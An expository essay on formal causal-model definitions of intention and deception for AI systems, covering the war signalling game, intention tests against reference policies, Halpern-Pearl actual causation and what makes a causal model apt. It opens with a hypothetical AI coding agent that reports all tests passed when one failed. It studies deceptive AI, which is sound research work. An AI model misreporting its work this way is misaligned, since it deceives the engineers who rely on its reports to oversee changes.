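# When equally good causal models disagree about whether an AI intended to deceive

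## What does it mean, in a causal model, for an AI to intend a false belief?

An AI coding agent reports that every test passed, although one had failed, and the engineer who reads the report approves the change. Two careful modellers each build a causal model of the episode from the same logs, but they choose different variables and reach opposite conclusions about whether the agent deceived the engineer.

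Many philosophers understand deception as something an agent does intentionally. A witness who misremembers a date, for example, may give a jury a false belief without deceiving anyone. To determine whether an AI system deceived someone, we therefore need to determine what it intended, and the system's own report is not enough to settle that. Since the late 2010s, researchers in AI and causality have developed definitions of intention, belief and deception based on what an agent would have done in different circumstances. Working that out requires a causal model, a mathematical description of how the parts of a situation depend on one another.

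Some researchers take the simpler approach of looking only at outputs. Peter Park and colleagues proposed a well-known definition on which a system deceives if it regularly causes false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or goals of its own. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, grants that this definition is useful for sorting risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a system misled someone. He gives the example of a machine that flips two coins. The first determines whether the machine announces that it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. One time in four, it trades and hides the fact. Someone judging by the output alone would call those runs deceitful, even though no part of the machine selects concealment for its effect on anyone.

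So the definitions need intention, which has no settled formal account. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists several rival proposals and notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown's textbook on multiagent systems called the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". This section covers one of the more recent proposals, the one its inventors built into a definition of deception.

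### Causal models and causal games

A causal model consists of variables and equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses the example of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. Let A be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 otherwise. Let O₁ be 1 if the five die and 0 otherwise, and let O₂ be 1 if the one dies and 0 otherwise. The equations are O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A. A variable's range is the set of values it can take, which for each variable here is {0, 1}.

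The model takes as given the outside factors that led the bystander to pull the lever or leave it alone. A setting assigns a value to every outside factor. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, solving the equations in order then gives a single value for everything else. A modeller who is unsure which setting is the real one assigns probabilities to the settings. The definitions in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) likewise place all the randomness in the variables that have no causes inside the model.

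An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and leaves the other equations as they are. Suppose the bystander pulled the lever. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we replace the equation for A with A = 0 and solve the model again, which gives a world where the five die and the one lives. Intervening on a variable is different from learning its value. If we learn that the man on the side track survived, we can infer that the bystander did not pull the lever. But if a passer-by drags the man clear, which is an intervention setting O₂ to 0, the lever stays where it was. Gentler interventions replace a variable's equation with a new equation instead of a constant, and the intention test will need one of these.

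When the situation contains agents with aims, the model becomes a causal game. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) divides the game's variables into three kinds. Chance variables describe the state of the world, decision variables describe what the agents choose, and utility variables describe their payoffs. In the paper's example, a worker is either hard-working or lazy (chance), the worker decides whether to go to university and a firm decides whether to offer a job (decisions), and each gains or loses as a result (utilities). An arrow into a decision variable shows what the agent can observe when choosing. The firm can observe whether the worker went to university but not whether the worker is hard-working, so its decision has an arrow from the first variable and none from the second. The game does not give decision variables equations. *Discovering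 Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains that the game specifies only the information available at each decision, and the agent supplies a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

The rest of this section uses a smaller game, the war game from *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023). A signaller S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. S knows its type, but its opponent T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this choice and then either attacks or holds off. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong S alone, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T does not attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

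S does best by always defending, and T does best by attacking only if S retreats. Neither gains by changing policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. Because S defends whether it is strong or weak, T learns nothing about S's type from seeing it defend. The odds that S is strong stay at nine to one, so T is right not to attack nine times in ten. In the remaining case, S is weak but defends anyway, and T does not attack. The question is whether S deceived T in that case.

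### From the traditional definition to the formal one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A man who packs a suitcase in plain view so that a thief will think the house is empty deceives without saying anything, and a person can also deceive by saying only true things. AI systems can also mislead with true statements. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports on a computer-game character that used misdirection, through true statements and slanted framing, in 95.8 per cent of its deceptions.

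Two objections to the traditional definition bear on the war game. The philosopher Thomas Carson argued that a deceiver need not think the belief is false, as long as they don't think it is true. If Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, then on Carson's view he has deceived her. The other objection is that deception doesn't require creating a new false belief, because sustaining an existing one can be enough. In the war game, T thought from the start that S was probably strong. When a weak S defends, it withholds the retreat that would have corrected T, without raising T's confidence.

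Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors turned this material into a formal definition in a 2023 paper, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. As Sahbane and colleagues restate it, S deceives T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about φ, which is to say that T believes φ and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

The last condition follows Carson rather than the tradition. Starace and colleagues use the same three conditions in their 2026 scheme for grading research on deceptive algorithms.

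The first condition requires S to intend T's decision. T must also hold a false belief, but S need not have intended it. In the traditional definition, and in Carson's, the deceiver intentionally causes the false belief itself. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which studies language models, also ties intention to belief. It defines deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts in order to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Tying intention to the decision is practical because T's decision, unlike T's belief, is already a variable in the game, so one can intervene on it directly. This choice also has a drawback, which becomes clear once numbers are added to the game.

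### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

The formal definition of belief is based on the agent's behavior rather than on a variable in the model. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Applying this definition means imagining that the agent has information it may not actually have.

Let φ be "S is strong". When S is weak and defends, T holds off. T would also have held off if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. T meets both conditions of the test, so it believes that S is strong, and this belief is false because S is weak.

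S always defends, whichever type it observes, so the second half of the test fails for φ, "S is strong". S therefore does not believe φ, and the third condition holds. By the same reasoning, S does not believe that it is weak, although it has observed that it is. On this test, an agent whose behaviour never responds to a proposition can believe neither the proposition nor its negation. (Sahbane and colleagues write at this point that S does not believe it is weak. That is correct on their test, but the definition requires that S not believe it is strong.) The war game counts as deception only because the formal definition follows Carson, requiring that S not believe φ rather than that S believe φ to be false. Under the traditional requirement that S believe φ to be false, with belief still judged by behaviour, a signaller that always bluffs would not count as deceiving.

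A behavioural test doesn't require looking inside the agent, but it assumes that the agent's responses are stable enough to be informative. Language models may not meet this assumption. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a model's behaviour counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believes, and that these beliefs are hard to determine because they change easily with context and because models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to role-play.

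### The intention test

The last and most important condition is intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would have made some other course of action at least as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money were coming to him anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would have started the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed regardless.

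Some acts have several reasons, none sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if giving offered only one of these. If any one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would still give. We therefore have to guarantee a group of outcomes together. But that group could include the charity's newsletter, which she also receives but does not care about, and the newsletter would then wrongly count as intended. To exclude it, we require the group to be minimal, meaning that no smaller group would make keeping her money as good as giving.

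The same thing happens with settings. Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation algorithm that shows addictive videos so that a user will keep watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which also counts as watching. The algorithm's choice makes no difference on those nights, so it would be wrong to say that it intended the watching then. We therefore guarantee an outcome only in certain settings, and require the list of settings to be minimal as well.

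Put together, the formal test compares the agent's actual policy π with a reference policy π̂, an alternative way of acting that the agent could have adopted. Let Y be a group of variables and W the settings, chosen separately for each variable, in which its outcome is held fixed. The agent intended the outcomes of Y in those settings if, for some reference policy,

> expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, when Y takes the values it would have had under π in the settings W,

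and if no smaller Y or W would satisfy the inequality. On the left stands what the agent in fact expected to get. On the right stands what it would get by acting otherwise while still receiving the outcomes in question, as a gift. Outside W the variables in Y follow their ordinary equations. This is the gentler kind of intervention mentioned earlier, since it replaces an equation in some settings and leaves it alone in the rest. An outcome that belongs to a qualifying group is one of the things the agent intended, even if the group has other members.

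The modeller chooses the reference policies, and that choice can change which outcomes count as intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose earlier test was the model for this one, give an example. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, for a total of 8. Programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics, for a total of 6. He picks programme 1. If the reference policy is programme 2, guaranteeing the five schools would raise its total to 9, from five schools and five clinics less the cost. The schools alone are enough to make him switch, so he intended only the schools. If the reference policy is doing nothing, guaranteeing the schools would bring him 5 and guaranteeing the clinics would bring him 4, both less than the 8 he gets from programme 1. He would switch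 only if both were guaranteed, which would bring him 9 at no cost, so he intended both the schools and the clinics.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that leaving this choice open might seem to invite ad hoc reasoning. They answer that there are often principled grounds for it, since people commonly compare their actions with a default, such as doing nothing, or with what others expect of them. They add that the set should sometimes include the action that society regards as the moral one. Sahbane and colleagues use an honest policy, which is the natural candidate for judging deception.

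### The war game in numbers

The 2024 test covers models with a single decision, but the war game has two, so we hold T's policy fixed at "attack only if S retreats". T's response then becomes an ordinary variable in S's environment, with its own equation. The honest reference policy is for S to defend if strong and retreat if weak.

If S is strong, it defends under both the always-defend policy and the honest policy, T holds off, and S gets 3. If S is weak, defending keeps T away but goes against S's type, so S gets 2. Under the honest policy, a weak S retreats, which fits its type, but T attacks and S gets 1. The expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 for always defending and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 for honesty.

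If T is now guaranteed not to attack, a weak S can retreat safely and collect the full 3, so the honest policy's expected payoff rises to 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.0. This is more than 2.9, so the inequality holds and S intended "no attack".

The guarantee covered more settings than it needed to. When an honest S is strong, it defends, and T does not attack even without the guarantee. Fixing "no attack" only in the weak setting raises the honest policy's value to 3.0, while fixing it only in the strong setting leaves that value at 2.8, so the minimal list of settings contains only the weak one. The table gives these figures and those for a third policy, retreating regardless of type.

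| Policy of S | No guarantee | "No attack" guaranteed if S is weak | "No attack" guaranteed if S is strong | "No attack" guaranteed in both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Relative to honesty, S intended "no attack" when it was weak but not when it was strong. The weak setting is also the one in which T's belief is false, so all three conditions hold there and S deceives T. Sahbane and colleagues' procedure for detecting deception likewise goes through the settings one at a time and returns a positive result if the conditions all hold in any one of them.

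The bottom row shows that the result depends on the choice of reference policies. If the modeller had compared S's policy only with always retreating, guaranteeing "no attack" would not have made the two equally good, because a strong S that retreats still loses the point for acting according to type. Avoiding an attack would then not have been a sufficient reason by itself.

The verdict is less sensitive to the payoffs and probabilities. Let safety from attack be worth *a* to S, and acting according to type be worth *b*. A weak S gets *a* by defending, *b* by retreating, and *a* + *b* by retreating under the guarantee. It therefore does better by bluffing whenever *a* is larger than *b*, but with the guarantee it always does better by being honest. The probability that S is weak doesn't affect the verdict, as long as S is more likely to be strong than weak, so that T still doesn't attack.

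A small change to the game shows a drawback of attaching the intention to T's decision. Suppose that T chases anything that retreats, strong or weak, and otherwise behaves as before. S still defends when weak, T still holds off but would have attacked had it known, and the sums are still 2.9, 2.8 and 3.0, so the formal definition still counts this as deception. But if we guaranteed T's false belief instead of T's decision, an honest, weak S would retreat and T would chase it anyway, despite thinking it strong. Honesty would therefore still yield 2.8. In this version S defends because retreating invites pursuit, not because it wants T to hold the false belief. A philosopher in the traditional line could reasonably refuse to call that deception, since S did not intend the belief. In the original game, testing for an intended belief gives the same answer as testing for an intended decision,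 because there T attacks a retreating S only because the retreat reveals that S is weak.

### Intended outcomes and actual causes

Intention in this sense depends on actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another, rather than whether events of that sort generally do. Checking whether the effect would have happened without the cause is not enough when there is a backup. In a stock example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repeat, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she does not. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Under their definition, we can hold other variables at their actual values while changing the candidate cause. Billy did not in fact throw. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is an actual cause.

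Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only what its decision actually caused, according to the agent's own causal model. The proof relies on the list of settings being minimal. If the reference policy would have led to the same outcome as the actual policy in some setting, fixing the outcome there would change nothing, so a minimal list would not contain that setting. Therefore, in every setting where the agent intended the outcome, the reference policy would have led to a different one. In the war game, for example, a weak S that followed the honest policy would have retreated, and T would have attacked.

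The argument establishes more than actual causation, since it never has to hold anything else fixed. It requires that the outcome would not have happened without the decision. So an agent cannot intend an outcome that would have happened whatever it did. If Suzy knows that Billy will throw whenever she does not, on this test she does not intend the shattering, although her throw causes it. She would need some other reason to throw, such as wanting to be the one who does it, so this verdict is less harsh than it may sound.

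Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intending to bring about a particular outcome does not link intention to causation, and Ward and colleagues regard adding that link as an improvement. In the recommendation algorithm example, the older account implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only on the nights when the user has fallen asleep, because that is the best result for the algorithm. Yet it is also the only result the algorithm cannot influence.

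The phrase "in the agent's own causal model" matters because whether an agent intended something depends on how the agent represents the situation. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by that accident, because in Louis's model the pedestrian and his uncle were two different people.

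We usually can't obtain that representation for an AI system, so a second version of the test uses behaviour instead. The tester guarantees the outcome in the real environment and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, the system intended the outcome. In the war game, a signaller that kept adapting would switch from always defending to honesty once "no attack" was certain in the weak setting, because honesty would then have a payoff of 3.0, compared with 2.9 for always defending. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent chooses an optimal policy under every intervention and departs from the reference policy only for a strictly higher payoff.

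They have tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, and they acknowledge that such inferences assume that the observer and the agent share a causal model of the environment. When nobody can check what model the system uses, the observer has to write one down, choosing its variables and the range of each, before testing for intention.

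## What makes a causal model apt, and how much do the conditions leave open?

Two observers can model the same event differently, get every equation right, and still disagree about what caused what. In the standard example, another version of the Suzy and Billy story, both of them throw. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. Billy's rock is also on target but arrives after the bottle has shattered. Most people say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the shattering.

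The obvious model, which Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, calls naive, has three variables. ST is 1 if Suzy throws and 0 otherwise, BT does the same for Billy, and BS is 1 if the bottle shatters. The equation for the bottle is

> BS = ST or BT.

This is correct, since either rock would have been enough. But Suzy and Billy have interchangeable places in it, so any definition of causation that relies only on the equation must treat their throws alike. Halpern therefore adds two variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting the bottle while it is still intact:

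> SH = ST  
> BH = BT and not SH  
> BS = SH or BH.

With three variables both throws are causes of the shattering, and with five only Suzy's is.

A definition of causation therefore needs an account of which models we may apply it to. Philosophers call a model apt if it is fit for deciding causal questions about a given situation. McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that equations alone can't be apt or inapt. They need an interpretation, which states what each value of each variable stands for, and a situation to describe. Definitions of intent need the same kind of account, because the intention test is also a calculation within a model.

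### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the definition behind these two answers in 2005. Suppose that, in the actual setting, X has the value x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is a group of other variables, W, and a list of values for them, w, such that
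   - (a) with W held at w, changing X to some other value prevents the outcome; and
   - (b) with X at its actual value, the outcome still occurs when we hold W, or any part of W, at w, even if we also put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. (X may be several variables at once. If dropping a match caused a fire, this condition stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from counting as a cause as well.)

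In the three-variable model, let W be Billy's throw and hold it at 0. The bottle then shatters if Suzy throws and survives if she doesn't, so her throw is a cause. By the same reasoning with the names exchanged, Billy's throw is also a cause.

In the five-variable model this still works for Suzy. For Billy, if we hold Suzy's throw at 0, the bottle shatters only if he throws, which satisfies part (a). But part (b) allows us to put BH back to its actual value of 0, since Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle. Then neither rock hits, and the bottle survives although Billy throws. No other choice of W satisfies both parts, so his throw is not a cause.

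The values in w need not be the actual ones, and in this respect the definition is more permissive than the version in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work on intention, which lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. The choice of model matters on that version too. In the three-variable model, the bottle shatters whatever Suzy does if we hold Billy's throw at its actual value of 1, so her throw is not a cause by itself, but in the five-variable model, holding BH at its actual value of 0 is enough to make her throw a cause.

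The words "or any part of W" deal with an example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C does. If we suppose that B fires and C doesn't, the prisoner's death depends on whether A loaded the gun. But if we change only what C does, so that neither B nor C fires, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading was not a cause of the death.

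In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) conclude from the rock-throwing case that a modeller needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause in order to argue that one event was the cause and a rival was not. Lawyers similarly use evidence about the side from which a bullet entered to show that one gunman's bullet killed the victim and another's did not.

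### Conditions that everyone accepts

McDonald surveys the conditions that philosophers have placed on apt models. She finds general agreement on accuracy, exclusive and exhaustive values, and independence, which she calls distinctness. Other conditions have supporters but no general agreement. Based on her references, the table shows the positions of two influential contributions, *Cause without Default* (2017) by Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer and the work of James Woodward, including *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2015). *The Problem of Variable Choice* starts from the observation that many methods of causal analysis reach different conclusions depending on the variables. A dash means only that McDonald does not list Woodward as a supporter.

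| Condition | Standing | Blanchard and Schaffer | Woodward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accepted | Support | Supports |
| Exclusive values | Accepted | Support | Supports |
| Exhaustive values | Accepted | Support | Supports |
| Independence | Accepted | Support | Supports |
| Serious possibilities | Disputed | Support | Supports |
| Intrinsic properties only | Disputed | Support | – |
| Stability | Disputed | Support | – |
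| Normality ordering | Disputed | Oppose | – |

A model is **accurate** if its values match what happened and the dependencies in its equations hold. This rules out, for example, an equation in which the bottle shatters only if both children throw. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct.

If the variables are poorly chosen, there may be no good equations relating them. In one of their examples, a careless camper will go camping in early June unless the forest burns in May, and if he goes, he will leave a campfire unattended and burn the forest down. Suppose a single variable records whether the forest burns in May, in June or not at all. The equations are then circular, because the camper's trip depends on that variable (a May fire keeps him at home) and the variable depends on his trip (he starts the June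 fire). One of the equations also implies that setting the forest alight in June would cause him to go camping at the start of the month. Using separate variables for May and June solves the problem.

**Exclusive values.** Two values of the same variable must not be able to occur together. If we replaced SH and BH with a single variable H, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle and 0 if Billy's does, H would have no value for the possible cases in which both rocks hit or neither does. A rock hits the bottle whichever value H takes, so nothing we do in this model can make the shattering depend on Suzy's throw.

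**Exhaustive values.** A variable's values must cover every way things could have gone. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a sergeant and a major who both order some soldiers to march. The soldiers march, and they would have done so on either order alone, but if the orders had conflicted, they would have obeyed the major. If each officer's variable has only the values "orders a march" and "gives no order", the orders can never conflict, so the model can't represent the major's priority. We need a third value, "gives some other order".

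The number of values a variable needs depends partly on the other variables in the model. A homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he pushes it hard. To explain why the door opened, the push variable needs only two values, "hard push" and "no hard push". But if the model also includes an alarm that any push sets off, the push variable needs three values: no push, an ordinary push and a hard push.

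It also depends on what we regard as possible. McDonald asks whether a variable for the colour of a bell pepper must include every visible colour or only the colours that peppers can have. A variable's possible values can also presuppose a fact. If a man dies just before his eightieth birthday, the values "dies then" and "lives on" both presuppose that he was born. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that his birth can't be a cause of his death in a model containing this variable.

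**Independence** requires every combination of values for different variables to be logically possible. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. If she had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying "hello" did not cause her to say it loudly. A model with one variable for saying "hello" and another for saying it loudly would let us set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", which is impossible.

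McDonald reports that, besides logical ties, Woodward excludes ties of definition and mathematics, ties between a whole and its parts, and supervenience, where one set of facts fixes another without causing it.

The condition is harder to apply than to state. Suppose a train is heading for a station, and an engineer throws a switch that sends it down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, so the train would have arrived either way, and most people deny that throwing the switch caused the arrival. But suppose a model has a separate variable for each track, with the values occupied and empty. If we hold the right track empty and suppose that the engineer left the switch alone, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so throwing the switch counts as a cause in this model.

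Whether this model is apt depends on whether the two track variables are independent. They are independent if there could have been a second train, but not if there could have been only one, because one train can't be on both tracks at once. McDonald argues that independence and exclusivity hold only relative to a decision about what could have varied, which she calls a modal profile. Halpern and Hitchcock would avoid the difficulty by using variables for whether each track is blocked, since any combination of those is possible. But with the right track held blocked, the train arrives only if the engineer throws the switch, so the switch is again a cause unless some further condition excludes the blocked track.

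### Serious possibilities and strange properties

The condition of serious possibilities would exclude it if a blocked track was too remote an alternative to consider. This condition requires an apt model to represent only alternatives that are realistic or relevant enough. Its best-known use concerns omissions. Suppose some plants die because nobody waters them. They would have lived if the Queen had watered them, so a model with a variable for her watering makes her failure to water them a cause of their death. If her watering them was never a serious possibility, the variable does not belong in the model.

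The condition also affects how many values a variable's range must include. If the major was only ever going to order a march or stay silent, two values are exhaustive after all. But it is hard to explain what makes a possibility serious. McDonald notes that if this depends on our interests or expectations, then what caused what also depends on them. Philosophers who think that causation is independent of us would have to find some other basis for seriousness.

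Other conditions restrict which properties a variable may represent. Everyone, including McDonald, has the property of being such that Socrates died in Athens in 399 BC. If Socrates had not died, McDonald would lack this property and Plato would not have grieved. So in a model with one variable for McDonald's having the property and another for Plato's grief, the first is a cause of the second.

To prevent this, Blanchard and Schaffer allow only intrinsic properties, those a thing has in itself and not through its relation to something else. McDonald objects that this excludes too much. Suppose that Xanthippe, Socrates's wife, did not love him but valued being married. Then becoming a widow is what made her sad, and being a widow is not intrinsic. A looser ban on "gerrymandered" properties, ones artificially pieced together from others, would allow widowhood, but it is vague.

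An example by Ned Hall shows that artificial variables can also cause problems even when a model's equations are accurate. In Halpern's telling, Alice reports how Betty will vote and David reports how Edward will. A is 1 if Alice reports that Betty will vote Democratic, and D is 1 if David reports that Edward will. B and E are the votes the tabulator records for Betty and Edward, again with 1 for Democratic. The equations are B = A and E = D. All four variables are 1, and David's report has no effect on Betty's record.

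We can replace A with a variable X that is 1 if the two reports agree and 0 if they don't. This loses no information, because we can work out A from X and D. But the equation for Betty's record becomes "B is 1 if X = D, and 0 otherwise", so changing D while holding X fixed changes B. In this model, David's report about Edward is a cause of what the tabulator records about Betty.

Hall called this result "plainly silly". Halpern replies that it is silly only for the story just told. Suppose that nobody speaks to Betty, and that a third person, Carol, knows only that Betty and Edward have the same preference. Then the tabulator does need David's report to work out Betty's preference. The reply shows that X can be a sensible variable, but it gives no general rule for when to use it. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends a result by Peter Spirtes to linear models in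 general. The result is that two different sets of variables can describe the same system equally well and can be translated into each other, which suggests that no set is the correct one. He then considers how far a preference for simpler systems, or for variables we can intervene on, would narrow the choice.

*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a constraint of the latter kind, under which a variable is suitable as a cause only if it is clear what intervening on it would involve. Total cholesterol is a natural variable, but it is too coarse to meet this constraint, because raising it could mean raising either of two kinds of cholesterol that affect the heart differently.

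### Normality

Consider an assassin who plans to poison a king's coffee but changes her mind. A bodyguard has already put an antidote in the cup, and the king survives. Let A be 1 if there is no poison, B be 1 if there is an antidote, and K be 1 if the king survives. Then K = A or B. This is the naive equation for the bottle, with different letters.

McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, compares this case with one in which Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a window at the same moment. It is natural to call each throw a cause of the window's breaking, but not to say that an antidote caused the king to survive when there was no poison. Yet the same equation is accurate in both cases, so aptness must require more than accuracy.

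The most common response is to add a normality ordering, which ranks worlds from more to less normal, where a world is a complete list of values for the model's variables. Part (a) of the Halpern-Pearl definition then also requires the world in which we have changed X and held W at w to be at least as normal as the actual world.

Halpern and Hitchcock illustrate this with a hospital of 100 doctors. Billy is ill, and doctor 1 is assigned to treat him but forgets. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so without a normality ordering, all 100 omissions are causes of his still being ill the next day. They rank worlds, with higher numbers for less normal ones. A world where the assigned doctor treats Billy has rank 1, the actual world, where nobody does, has rank 2, and a world where an unassigned doctor treats him has rank 3. We may consider the world where doctor 1 treats him because it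 is more normal than the actual one, but not the world where doctor 57 does, because it is less normal. Only doctor 1's omission is therefore a cause. Requiring models to include only serious possibilities could give the same result by leaving treatment by doctor 57 out of the model.

The normality ranking has to be right in detail. To make the antidote a cause of the king's survival, we have to imagine coffee with poison and no antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock say that this is less normal than what actually happened, which was antidote and no poison, so the antidote is not a cause. But their proposed ranking gives coffee with neither substance rank 0, coffee with either one rank 1, and coffee with both rank 2. Poison alone is then exactly as normal as antidote alone, so the ranking does not rule out the antidote as a cause. To get the answer they want, the ranking must treat poisoning coffee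 as less normal than putting an antidote in it.

We can also get that answer by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, which gives the king's case the same structure as the five-variable model of the rocks. The antidote is then no longer a cause, for the same reason that Billy's throw isn't. Blanchard and Schaffer use such examples to argue that a model that includes enough of the situation needs no normality ordering. Halpern disagrees, partly because normality evidently influences people's causal judgements, and partly because nobody has shown that extra variables can always replace the ordering.

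Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge the worry that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Anyone who wants to deny that A caused B can rank the actual world as more normal than every world that would show that it did. They answer that psychologists have learned a good deal about which norms people use. Some are statistical, such as when a man usually leaves work. Others are moral judgements, the rules of an institution, or standards for how a heart or a spark plug should work. But these norms can conflict, and McDonald objects that a complete theory would have to specify which of them count and how to weigh them against each other.

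### Stability

Stability requires that a verdict not flip when we add variables to the model. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that if a causal claim is true in one model, false when we add a variable and true again when we add another, opposing counsel in court can fairly object to stopping at any particular model. If the verdict eventually settles, the model where it settles is a good place to stop. In 2010 they called for a mathematical account of when verdicts settle, and Halpern later supplied part of one.

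Some additions to a model change the event it describes. For example, Billy's throw would become a cause if we gave it a second route to the bottle, one that Suzy's rock could not block. So Halpern considers only conservative extensions. An enlarged model M′ is a conservative extension of M if it keeps M's outside factors and variables and if, in any setting, each old variable has the same value in M′ as in M whenever the other old variables are all set to the same values in both models. He compares this to looking at a situation through a better magnifying glass, where we may see new details but everything we knew about the old variables still holds. The five-variable model of the rocks is a conservative extension of the three-variable one.

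His first theorem shows that this is not enough for stability. There is an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, in which the answer to "Is A = 1 a cause of B = 1?" alternates between no and yes.

We can picture the construction with a red lamp and a green lamp on the same master switch. Both are on, and neither affects the other, so the red lamp's being on is not a cause of the green lamp's being on. Then we add two variables in turn:

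- X is 1 whenever the master switch is on, and the green lamp goes out if the red lamp is off and X is 0. As long as nobody intervenes on X, the lamps behave exactly as before, so the extension is conservative. But if we hold X at 0, the green lamp stays on only if the red lamp is on. The red lamp's being on is now a cause.
- Y copies X. We also change the green lamp's equation, so that it goes out if the red lamp is off while X and Y are both 0, or if the red lamp is on while X and Y differ. Left alone, Y always matches X, so this extension is conservative too. To make the red lamp a cause we still have to hold X at 0, but part (b) of the definition now allows us to put Y back to its actual value of 1. X and Y then differ, and the green lamp goes out although the red lamp is on. The red lamp's being on is no longer a cause.

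Adding another such pair of variables flips the answer twice more, and we can go on adding pairs without end.

Halpern finds the theorem disconcerting but doubts that it matters much in practice, since the flips depend on abnormal values such as X = 0. His second result makes this precise. It uses the definition with the normality requirement, and it needs two assumptions about the ordering. The extension must be conservative about normality as well: if changing some of the old variables gives a world at least as normal as the actual one in M, it must also do so in M′, and vice versa. The ordering must also respect the equations for the new variables. This means that no world in which a new variable departs from the value that its equation gives it in the actual setting is as normal as the actual world. Then, for a single variable X in a given setting:

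> If X = x is not a cause of an outcome in M, it is not a cause of that outcome in M′.

In the lamp example, X = 0 departs from the equation for X, so we can no longer use it to count the red lamp as a cause.

The guarantee is only that a non-cause stays a non-cause. A cause can still stop being one, as Billy's throw does when we add the variables for the hits. The guarantee is also weaker for causes made up of several events. Halpern describes an election in which two scanners record the same vote. At first the two records together are not a cause of the candidate's victory, because one of them is already a cause by itself and the other is superfluous. After one addition to the model they are a cause together, and after another they are not. Under the same assumptions, a set of events can't go from being a cause to not being one and then back again.

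Halpern calls the assumption about normality "quite a strong one" because the ordering ranks lists of values for the variables inside the model and generally ignores the actual setting. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we imagine a world in which neither child throws. That world violates the equations in the actual setting, where both children threw, but there is nothing abnormal about children not throwing rocks. If the ordering had to respect the equations for the throws, we could not show that Suzy's throw was a cause. Requiring the ordering to respect the equations for the new variables assumes that the values they actually took were the normal ones.

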